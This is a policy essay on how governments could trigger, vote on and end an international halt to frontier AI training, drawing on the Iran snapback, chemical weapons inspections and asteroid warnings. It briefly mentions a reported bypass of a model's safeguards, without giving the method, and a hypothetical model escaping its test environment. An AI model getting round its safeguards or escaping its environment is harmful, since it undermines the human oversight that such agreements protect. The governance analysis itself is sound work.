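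The remaining 18 per cent of capacity is spread over the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Other states could therefore defeat a long halt but probably not a short one, and the United States and China could pressure them through chip exports and sanctions.

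Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but has no seat at the UN, so a vote of UN members would leave it out. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts under a separate agreement although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Who decides in the draft treaties

In the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can act only by consensus, so each has a veto in practice. A technical body under a Director-General coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the limits, but either country can veto its decisions. Other states would accept the same limits but have no vote on the Council, although the Council could invite some of them to its discussions or add them as members later.

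*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of that text, but its governing bodies are more like the UN's. A conference in which every state has one vote sets overall policy and the budget. A fifteen-member council makes most other decisions by majority vote. The Security Council's five permanent members have reserved seats on it but no veto. On substantive matters, the council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then votes. Its quorum is ten, so six members could in principle outvote both the United States and China.

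Under both drafts, the Director-General can change the compute limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. In the two-country draft, either government could let an emergency tightening lapse, while in the companion draft a majority decides. The same voting rules apply to relaxing the limits.

Neither draft has a trigger for the halt itself, because each would ban large training runs as soon as it took effect. An earlier draft, published by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in 2023, also starts with a ban on training above a global compute cap. It leaves states to negotiate the agency that would enforce the cap.

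The two-country draft starts with a ban on training, so a veto by either the United States or China would keep the ban in place. Under a standby agreement with the same voting rule, a veto by either country would prevent a halt from starting, and training would continue.

Under the two-country draft, one government can also keep a run from starting, but it cannot stop a run already under way if the other government objects. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from both an American inspector and a Chinese one. Once a run starts, the technical body can pause it if monitoring shows worrying capabilities, but either government can veto the pause.

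Scher and colleagues argue against delaying a halt because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities. If such a model already existed when governments voted, they would have to control its use as well as further training. More chips would also have spread by then, and some might be in secret facilities. The companion draft likewise advises governments against merely keeping the option to stop.

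These are good reasons to fear that a vote would come too late. But an immediate ban needs the consent of the same two governments before they have seen the evidence that might persuade them. A standby agreement requires less of them when they sign. Scher and colleagues also expect governments to move gradually, and propose reaching their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

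### What governments have said at the UN

The Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, and Russia questioned whether the subject belonged there. Further debates in December 2024 and September 2025 also ended without a resolution. In September 2026 the Council heard the heads of AI labs discuss loss of control.

The General Assembly's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a broader membership but less power. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. The Dialogue covers only non-military AI, and its co-chairs summarise the discussion. Governments without large AI companies can state their concerns there, but the Dialogue cannot order anyone to stop training AI models.

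The United States and China have agreed on AI when doing so required little of them. In 2024 China supported a US-led UN General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States supported a Chinese-led one on helping poorer countries use the technology. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This shared limit was not a treaty, and it did not require either country to give up anything it was known to be doing.

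The United States has since become more hostile to UN involvement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, although the panel can only advise.

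China speaks more warmly of the UN and in 2025 proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposed using technological advantages to hold others back. Beijing might see a halt that preserved an American lead as a way to hold China back.

The United States has objected mainly to international bodies, which leaves more room for a direct agreement with China. The talks planned for the September 2026 summit are a more likely place for one than the UN, though neither government has presented those talks as a negotiation over a halt.

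### The order of 12 June 2026

A government that votes for a halt must also be able to stop its own companies. At the end of 2025, five American companies held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The American government withdrew two Anthropic models in June 2026, which shows that it can act against a company quickly and may give little explanation.

The dispute began when an Amazon researcher reported a way round the safeguards on Fable 5 and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the administration (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends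 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The requirement applied worldwide and covered the company's own foreign employees.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known. Other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every developer would stop essentially all releases of new frontier models. It still complied and withdrew both models from all users.

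The legal basis for the directive was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but it had never used one so broadly, against every foreign national in the world.

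Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had evaluated the risk itself and had not acted based on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said assessment was the job of another part of the department.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and access returned the next day (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

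One official's signature was enough to force a stop within hours, but the secrecy made his reasons hard to judge. Anthropic was already on a Pentagon blacklist, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted, and some observers suspected that the government was singling it out. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also develops competing models. None of this shows that the order was improperly motivated, but publishing the evidence would have helped outsiders to judge.

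The order also applied only to foreigners, including foreign governments, though Anthropic then extended the withdrawal to everyone. Other states could reasonably see such a measure as protecting an American advantage. The order did not require Anthropic to stop training either. Export law controls who may receive a technology, so a president who had agreed to an international halt would need a different power to carry it out.

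### Who could order a stop under the bills before Congress

None of the bills before Congress in early December 2026 had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The table adds two proposals that would give the decision to someone else.

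| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Main condition or difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | New Commerce regulator | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | New Commerce regulator | Government could also limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Ted Lieu's "kill switch" bill | Department of Homeland Security | Only in certain emergencies |
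| Anthropic's leaked draft | A court, at the government's request | Government must show an imminent catastrophic risk |

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported Lieu's proposal in July. A Senate draft from September would also let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on developers (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

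Under the MONITOR Act, an official who has doubts about a model can withhold approval, and the developer has to wait. Anthropic's draft would make the government prove its case while the developer carried on. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. A court hearing would answer Anthropic's June complaint about secret evidence, but it would also suit the company's commercial interests.

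Anthropic's test would be poorly suited to an international halt. Suppose the United States and China voted to stop because several models were improving faster than researchers could make them safe. An American judge could agree that they were and still find that no single model posed an imminent catastrophe. The United States would then be unable to carry out the halt it had voted for, unless Congress had made the international vote a sufficient legal ground for it.

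The SAFE AI Act comes closest to granting power over training, because a limit on capability growth could force a developer to slow or delay a run. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Two Democrats and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, support the draft's outline, which Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office released in November.

American law adds another possible veto. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and in 1999 the Senate rejected a nuclear test ban treaty that the president had already signed. With a standby agreement, senators could vote before an emergency, and Congress could grant the necessary powers at the same time. The president could then vote for a halt without new approval from Congress.

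### One state, one vote

One reason to give every state an equal vote is that an AI catastrophe could harm people everywhere, including in the many countries that have no frontier developer and no other way to object. If all 193 UN members joined and the treaty required two-thirds of them to agree, 129 votes would start a halt, and neither leading state could block it alone.

The main problem with a vote is that most of the governments voting would have little AI training to give up. The United States and China could refuse to join the system, or ignore a decision that went against them. Poorer states might also vote against a halt because they wanted better AI for their hospitals and schools, or because a richer government had threatened to cut their aid.

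Great powers sometimes accept majority voting. No country has a veto on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which in 2006 voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. But the board could not impose sanctions. That decision belonged to the Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

### Weighted votes

Weighted votes give more influence to the states that would bear more of the cost. They could make a treaty acceptable to governments that would never let 129 others shut down their data centres. If the weights depended on declared chips, states would also have a reason to declare their chips. The International Monetary Fund uses weighted votes, and the United States holds about a sixth of them, enough to block decisions that need 85 per cent of the vote.

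If votes on an AI halt were weighted by Epoch AI's shares, no threshold would make agreement between the United States and China both necessary and sufficient. The United States would have 72 votes out of 100, China 10 and everyone else 18. A simple majority would let the United States decide alone. To make China's consent necessary, the treaty would have to require more than 90 votes, but the United States and China would have only 82 between them, so they could not start a halt without help from others.

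Negotiators could instead agree on the weights. For example, they could give each of the two leaders 35 votes and all other states 30 in total, and require 70 votes to start a halt. Both leaders' votes would then be necessary and sufficient for a halt, so the other states' votes would never change the result.

Weighting votes by measured computing capacity would also cause disputes over which chips to count. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing capacity by the end of 2025. Counting them would reward China for breaking American export controls, but excluding them would give China less reason to reveal them.

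### Two keys

Under a two-key rule, a halt starts only when both the United States and China agree, much as two officers must turn their keys to launch a missile. The advantage is that both governments have consented by the time the duties begin, so each has a stake in making the halt work. Two governments can also consult faster than 193, and might agree within days if they trusted the same evidence.

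The main weakness of a vote between the two leading AI countries is that either can refuse. The country in the lead has the most to lose from stopping, and may think it can manage the danger better than its rival. The other might agree only in return for lower tariffs or fewer chip controls, as permanent members of the Security Council have traded vetoes for unrelated concessions. Other countries would have no say, even if they were the most likely to be harmed.

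Requiring more governments to approve a halt would give more states a say, but it would also make a refusal more likely. If each government had a 70 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, two would both agree 49 per cent of the time and five would all agree only 17 per cent. Real governments influence one another, so the true figures could be higher. If either of the two leading countries could start a halt alone, the one that was behind could stop its rival's AI development whenever it liked.

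## Combined designs: reversed votes, graded alerts and expiry dates

Under a two-key rule, either government can prevent a halt by doing nothing. Under a reversed vote, like the one in the International Energy Agency's oil-sharing system, the measure starts unless enough governments vote to stop it. Drafters can also make less burdensome precautions automatic and leave more burdensome ones to a decision, or give a halt an expiry date so that governments risk less by agreeing to it.

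### Who gains from a reversed vote

A voting rule can decide whether a council acts, even if no government changes its opinion. Suppose that in a council of 51 governments, 20 want to act, 15 are against, and 16 are undecided or would rather not offend anyone. If acting takes 30 votes, nothing happens. If the action happens automatically unless three-quarters of the council, or 39 governments, vote to stop it, it goes ahead, because the opponents would have only 31 votes even if all 16 undecided governments joined them.

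In a council of *n* members where stopping a measure takes *b* votes,

*n* − *b* + 1

members can protect the measure by abstaining. Here that is 13. When approval takes 30 votes, 22 members can defeat the measure by abstaining. Diplomats often abstain to avoid a quarrel, so it can matter more which side an abstention helps than how large the majority has to be.

A reversed vote shifts influence from hesitant governments to whoever is allowed to start the process, which in the oil agreement is the Secretariat. Where a single government can start it, opponents who expect to lose the vote have a reason to dispute that government's right to do so.

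### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Resolution 2231 of the UN Security Council lifted the UN's part of those sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore them if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to do so. The negotiators therefore wrote in a procedure known as snapback:

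1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the relief within 10 days, the Council's president has to propose one.
3. The Council votes on that resolution within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, the old sanctions return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

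In *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a page of updates to their handbook on Council procedure, Sievers and Daws (2021) explain why some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". The Council votes on keeping the relief, so a veto brings the sanctions back. The resolution also fails if it gets fewer than nine votes, which gives any seven members the same power. France or Britain could complain and then veto the resolution alone, while Germany, a participant with no permanent seat, would have needed other members' help to block it.

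All fifteen Council members supported Resolution 2231, including Russia and China, which were giving up a veto. Galbraith (2015) suggests in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* that such clauses help because members hesitate to pass resolutions that are hard to undo. Snapback made the sanctions relief easy to undo, so Western governments could grant it with less risk. Russia and China got the relief at once, and the snapback power was due to expire with the rest of the resolution on 18 October 2025.

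### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018. In August 2020, after failing to get the Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran, it tried to use snapback. Its lawyers argued, in a document circulated by the United Nations (2020), that the resolution named the United States as a participant and so gave it a right to complain, whatever it had done since. The EU's foreign policy chief, who coordinated the deal, replied that the United States had stopped participating and so no longer counted as a participant.

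Thirteen of the fifteen members wrote to the Council's president to reject the American notification, according to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our August Forecast* (2020). Indonesia, which held the presidency, declined to take the matter further because members disagreed, and the Council never voted on continuing the relief.

On 19 September the United States announced that the sanctions were back. This was correct if its notification was valid, since the Council had not voted to keep the relief, but an invalid notification would never have started the 30 days. The resolution appointed nobody to decide whether the notification was valid. Davenport (2020), in *U.S., Allies Spar Over Iran Sanctions*, reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council he would do nothing to implement the sanctions while their status was uncertain. The United States threatened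 to punish countries that ignored the sanctions, but other governments carried on as before. In February 2021 the Biden administration withdrew the claim that the sanctions had returned.

### The European notification of 2025

France, Germany and the UK had a much stronger claim to be participants when they notified the Council on 28 August 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency had reported that Iran held nearly 50 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed, and had enriched some of it to 60 per cent, above the limit of 3.67 per cent. The three governments had threatened snapback for years. They probably acted when they did largely because a notification after mid-September would have left too little time before the power expired.

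On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. Four members supported it, nine opposed it and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese attempt to gain more time failed a week later by the same count, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports. The 30 days ended on 27 September. This time the UN Secretariat notified member states that the sanctions applied again, and it restored the sanctions list to its website.

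Russia and China rejected this. In letters summarised in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), they argued that the Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal and had not properly completed its dispute procedure. They added in October that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Council had finished considering the Iranian nuclear question. The Europeans replied that they had followed the procedure exactly, and the Council has no court to settle such disputes.

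The disagreement has left the sanctions with almost no UN supervision. The committee that oversees them has no chair. A panel of experts is supposed to investigate violations, but committee members must agree on the appointments by consensus, and in April 2026 China and Russia rejected the Secretariat's candidates, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). On 17 September 2026 eleven members voted to extend the panel's mandate, but China and Russia vetoed the extension. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, notes that the panel still had no members.

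The reversed vote worked as its designers intended. In the view of the Secretariat and most of the Council, the sanctions returned even though two permanent members tried to stop them. But the reversal covered only the return of the sanctions. Appointing the experts still required consensus, and renewing their mandate still required nine votes and no veto. An AI agreement could have the same trouble if a halt started automatically but governments then had to agree on who would inspect the data centres. It would be safer to appoint the inspectors in advance and keep them in post until someone replaces them.

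### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a reversed vote to get inspectors into a suspect site quickly. Under *Article IX*, any member can request an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The suspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at its border.

The treaty's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours after receiving the request to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If neither sits on the Council, 11 members can let the inspection go ahead by not objecting. If both do, 9 are enough.

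To discourage false accusations, the Council reviews the request again after the inspectors report. If it finds abuse, it considers whether the accuser should pay some of the cost. This order suits an emergency because arguments about motives don't delay the inspectors. It would suit a halt less well, because an accuser could repay the cost of an inspection but not the cost of stopping several countries' AI training.

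No state had used the procedure by July 2025, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections. Its *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports no requests since the treaty took effect in 1997, and says members had instead asked for other kinds of mission in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and elsewhere. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) considers what a first request might involve, following a gas attack that killed 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018.

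Governments probably hold back for several reasons. A request can reveal what their spies know, and inspectors who arrive too late may find nothing, which would embarrass the accuser and help the accused. The treaty also offers a gentler procedure, in which a suspected state has 10 days to answer questions. France made such a request jointly in March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but it did not deter Syria, which was a member at the time of the Douma attack.

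Disuse has affected preparations too. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their country, and 107 had given it no information about radio frequencies. These administrative duties are minor, but neglecting them could delay a team that is supposed to set off within hours. Members of an AI agreement might similarly neglect their preparations unless they held regular drills.

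Under the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council must approve an inspection, so 22 can prevent one by abstaining. During the negotiations, the United States and others wanted inspections to go ahead unless members voted to stop them, while China wanted a two-thirds majority for approval, and they compromised on 30 votes. Once an inspection has begun, the treaty switches to a reversed vote. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days and carry on unless a majority votes within 72 hours to stop them.

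That order makes sense for inspections, because the most sensitive moment is when foreigners first enter a military site. A halt, however, becomes more burdensome with every week it lasts. Drafters of an AI agreement might therefore do the reverse and make a halt easy to start but hard to prolong.

### Cheap steps first: asteroid 2024 YR4

A graded alert ties different measures to different levels of danger. Suppose that a measure costs *C* and would prevent a disaster costing *H*. Taking it is worthwhile on average if the probability of the disaster is higher than

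*C* / *H*.

A $1 million precaution against a $10 billion disaster is worth its cost once the probability of the disaster reaches 0.01 per cent, but a $1 billion precaution is worth it only at 10 per cent. A single threshold for both would be too high for the cheap measure or too low for the expensive one.

Astronomers use roughly this system for asteroids, with thresholds that prompt warnings and preparations but do not automatically trigger a spacecraft launch or an evacuation. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories and space agencies, notifies governments when an object more than about 10 metres across has over a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. A separate group of space agencies considers whether to plan a mission to deflect it. The recommended threshold for governments to start preparing on the ground is 10 per cent, if the impact could come within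 20 years.

A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to destroy much of a city, and by late January the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1 per cent. The network issued its notification on 29 January 2025. The space agencies' group met in early February and decided to wait for better observations, while astronomers pointed larger telescopes at the asteroid. NASA's estimate of the chance of impact peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February. By 24 February it had fallen to 0.004 per cent, and the network gave the all-clear that day, 26 days after its notification.

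The estimate rose before it fell because of how astronomers calculate it. Early observations leave a long strip of space through which the asteroid might pass. If every point on the strip is equally likely and the Earth lies somewhere within it, the probability of an impact is the Earth's width divided by the strip's length. For a strip 100 Earths long, the probability is 1 per cent. If better observations shorten the strip to 32 Earths, the probability rises to 3.1 per cent, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. Usually the strip then shrinks until it no longer includes the Earth, and the probability drops to almost nothing.

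If the estimates are sound, about 99 of every 100 objects that reach a 1 per cent chance of impact will miss. A rule that triggered an expensive response at that level would nearly always produce a false alarm. The asteroid network can notify early because a notification mainly uses telescope time.

There is no comparable way to calculate the odds of an AI disaster, because a test score or compute figure does not translate into a probability. Unlike an asteroid, AI developers can change their behaviour in response to a published threshold. Governments also had almost eight years before the asteroid's possible impact. But the same division of labour could work for AI, with a measurement starting an investigation and people deciding on anything more disruptive. The EU AI Act already does something similar. Developers must notify the Commission when a model passes a compute threshold, but officials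 decide whether to restrict it.

One objection is that governments will settle for the lowest step. The oil agency's members came to prefer releasing stocks to sharing oil, and many countries did little about COVID-19 after WHO declared an emergency, until it called the outbreak a pandemic. A deadline would help by requiring a decision on the next step, with reasons, a fixed number of days after the first alert.

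### How the measures end

Before governments start an expensive measure, they will want to know how they can end it. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* also lets its Secretariat start the process of ending emergency measures. Under Article 23, the Secretariat makes a finding when the loss of oil has fallen below the threshold, or is expected to soon. Officials and then ministers review the finding, and the measures end unless a special majority votes within the time limit to keep them. These steps take at most nine days.

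If the Secretariat makes no such finding, the measures continue unless the Governing Board ends them by a special majority under Article 24. A member that wants relief from the measures can ask the Secretariat for a finding, but the agreement sets no deadline for an answer. A member that asks for activation can go to the Management Committee, and through it to the Board, if the Secretariat makes no finding within 72 hours. A country that expected to give up oil could reasonably worry that the measures would outlast the shortage, and so have another reason to be cautious about starting them.

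WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. A short expiry makes the first decision easier because a mistaken decision lapses without further action. But it may do little to limit how long an emergency lasts, since the official who issued the advice can renew it, as Directors-General have done throughout the long polio emergency.

UN sanctions without an end date are at the other extreme. Ending them takes a new resolution, so any permanent member can keep them in place with a veto. The legal scholar David Caron called this the reverse veto in 1993, and Iraq became the best-known example. The Security Council imposed trade sanctions on Iraq in August 1990. By the late 1990s Russia, France and China wanted to ease or lift them, partly because of the suffering they caused, but the United States and Britain could block this. The Council lifted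 them only in May 2003, after the invasion.

Since then the Council has often given new sanctions an end date. Renewing them takes another resolution, so the veto now helps a permanent member that wants to end the sanctions instead of one that wants to keep them. In August 2023 thirteen members voted to renew sanctions on Mali, but Russia vetoed the renewal and the sanctions ended the next day. A government that doubts a measure can accept it more easily if it can end it later, but the target may wait for the measure to expire.

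Galbraith describes a further option, a clause that ends a measure when a named person or body reports that some condition holds. Neither veto then applies to the decision, but the condition must still make sense years later. In 1999 the Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban that were to end once the Secretary-General reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden. After he died in 2011, the condition could never be met, but later resolutions had already changed the sanctions so that they no longer depended on it. A condition such as "until researchers can detect deception in models" could similarly go out of date if developers started building models differently.

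The Council tried a more flexible approach in the former Yugoslavia. A resolution of September 1994 suspended some sanctions for 100 days if international mediators certified certain facts, but the sanctions could return within five days if the Secretary-General reported a problem. A similar arrangement for AI would let training resume on trial, so an official could approve it without being certain that the danger had passed, as long as they were ready to stop it again.

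### A combined design for AI

A standby agreement could combine these devices, with an independent official and a council of fifteen member states, including the United States and China. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Stage | What starts it | How governments can prevent it | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | An indicator crosses its threshold, or two member states ask | They cannot | 14 days |
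| Short halt | The official's written finding | 12 of 15 votes, or the United States and China together, within 72 hours | 42 days |
| Extended halt | 10 of 15 votes, including the United States and China | By withholding those votes | 180 days, renewable |

The review would be automatic because training would continue during it and a false alarm would take up only two weeks of inspectors' time. A developer that planned a run above 10²⁷ FLOP, or whose model broke out of its test environment, would have to notify the official within 24 hours, keep all its records and admit inspectors. Any of several indicators could start a review, so a developer that kept one low could still trigger a review through another.

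The official would have to publish a finding for or against a halt by the fourteenth day, and could order a halt earlier if the evidence was already clear. Missing the deadline would not start a halt, but any two members could then ask a standing panel of judges and technical experts to make the finding within 72 hours. This is meant to avoid what happened to Sweden in 1979, when it needed a majority because no finding had been made.

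After a halt order, developers would save their models and stop training within 48 hours. Four members could keep the halt in force by declining to vote against it. The United States and China could cancel it together but not alone. They would have this power because a halt that both opposed would fail anyway, and they might not join an agreement without that safeguard.

Reversing the vote makes a halt much more likely to go ahead. Leaving aside the other thirteen members, suppose again that each of the two governments has a 70 per cent chance of supporting a halt, independently of the other. A halt that needed both to approve would start 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), while one that stood unless both objected would stand 91 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3 × 0.3).

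Suppose an indicator crosses its threshold on 1 March. The official has until 15 March to make a finding. If the order comes on 15 March, training stops by 17 March, the deadline for cancelling the order is 18 March, and the halt expires on 26 April. An extension would last until 23 October. To keep the official from ordering one short halt after another, the agreement could limit them to a total of 84 days in any twelve months and require new evidence for each. Governments would then know the most training time they could lose to the official's short halts.

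An extension would need both leading states' consent because it could cost far more. If the reversed vote also applied to extensions, either state could keep the other's data centres idle indefinitely, as two permanent members kept the sanctions on Iraq in place. The resolution extending the halt would have to state what would end it. When the halt ended, training could resume for a 60-day trial period, during which the official could stop it again at five days' notice.

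### Where this design could fail

Developers might manipulate the indicators so that no review starts. Allowing two member states to request a review reduces that risk but gives rivals a way to harass the leader with repeated inspections. Limiting the number of requests and charging for frivolous ones would help. But members may be too cautious to make any requests, as they have been under the chemical weapons treaty.

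The official could be too afraid to order a halt. The design makes a halt easier to order and prevents any single government from vetoing it, but it can't make the official act on ambiguous evidence against the wishes of the US or Chinese government.

A government that disliked the order could also claim the order was never valid, as Russia and China did over Iran. It might say that the indicator was wrongly measured or that the official had missed a deadline. The agreement should therefore name the panel that decides such disputes, give it two weeks to rule, and keep the halt in force until it does. A state determined to ignore the halt could ignore the panel too, but it would then be openly breaking a procedure it had accepted. Other states could more easily justify a response, such as cutting off its supply of chips.

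Six weeks may be too short to find out what happened in an incident. The UN's scientific panel and the UK's AI Security Institute took about two to three months to report on the incidents of July 2026. At that pace, governments would have to vote on an extension before they had an independent account of the incident. A 90-day halt would allow more time, but governments would be less willing to let an official order one.

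The expiry date also gives each leading state a veto on the forty-second day. A government that wants to resume training can wait for the halt to expire, or ask for concessions in return for its vote. Developers would expect this and might keep their staff and chips ready to restart, perhaps with improvements developed during the halt. If so, the halt would allow time for an investigation but would do little to slow AI development unless governments used the six weeks to agree on something longer.

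## How the three triggers would handle the same AI emergencies

Expiry dates, reversed votes and automatic reviews each make up for a weakness in one of the plain triggers. Those weaknesses are easiest to see when all three triggers face the same emergency. In the hypothetical cases below, a laboratory finds overnight that a model has a dangerous ability, capabilities climb steadily past every agreed threshold, or a leading AI state disputes the evidence. How much a weakness matters depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do and how much a late one would do.

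### The cost of being wrong

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the cost of a needless halt and *L* the loss from a missed emergency. A government that halts has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the halt is a mistake only if there was no danger. One that carries on has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Halting is the better choice when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If *L* is 99 times *C*, a halt is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 1 per cent. This is the asteroid rule *C*/*H* in another form, with *L* as the loss from a miss minus the cost of the halt.

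These numbers are illustrative, and only the ratio between them matters. If *L* is 9 times *C*, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 999 times *C*, the threshold is 0.1 per cent. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) argues that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a security priority. The paper was not arguing for a halt, but using 5 per cent as the threshold for one would imply that a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm.

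Two honest governments can therefore agree on the evidence and still disagree about halting. Suppose one state would lose 1 unit from a halt and the leading AI state would lose 5, while each would lose 99 from a missed emergency. The first state should halt when the probability of an emergency reaches 1 per cent, and the leader at about 4.8 per cent. If the probability is between those figures, better tests would not settle the disagreement, but sharing the losses from the halt might.

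### The cost of being late

Now suppose the danger is real and the harm has a 2 per cent chance of occurring on any given day. Nobody has measured such a figure, so this is an assumption too. The chance that the harm comes within *d* days is

1 − 0.98^*d*.

That gives 2 per cent for a wait of 1 day, 15 per cent for 8 days and 37 per cent for 23 days. The oil agency's treaty allows up to 8 days to confirm an activation and 23 to carry it out. Other daily chances give very different results.

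| Daily chance of harm | Harm within 1 day | Within 8 days | Within 23 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 2% | 15% | 37% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | Almost 100% |

A longer wait raises the risk in every row, but by very different amounts. At a daily chance of 0.1 per cent, the slowest procedure adds only about two percentage points. At 50 per cent, even a one-day procedure is too slow half the time, and safeguards inside the developer's own systems would matter more than any treaty. The difference in risk between a 1-day and a 23-day procedure is largest, at 83 percentage points, when the daily chance is about 13 per cent.

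Waiting can also be useful, because an investigation may show that the alarm was false. Suppose investigators could settle the matter with certainty, and let *D* be the chance that the harm comes while they work. Halting at once is then better than investigating first only if

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L* × *D*).

If *L* is 99 times *C* and an investigation would take eight days, the option of investigating first raises the threshold for an immediate halt from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent when the daily chance of harm is 2 per cent. The threshold rises to 56 per cent when the daily chance is 0.1 per cent, but only to 1.7 per cent when it is 10 per cent. Whatever the exact numbers, the case for investigating first is weaker when harm could come sooner. These figures overstate that case, because real investigations usually take longer and are less conclusive.

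Both formulas assume that a halt prevents the harm. A halt stops training, but someone could still steal or misuse a dangerous model that already exists.

### How much warning there might be

Published forecasts mostly estimate when AI could become dangerous, and give much less information about how many days would pass between a clear sign of danger and the harm. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for when an incident should start an emergency response. Researchers also have no shared definition of loss of control, which *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says could make early warnings hard to recognise.

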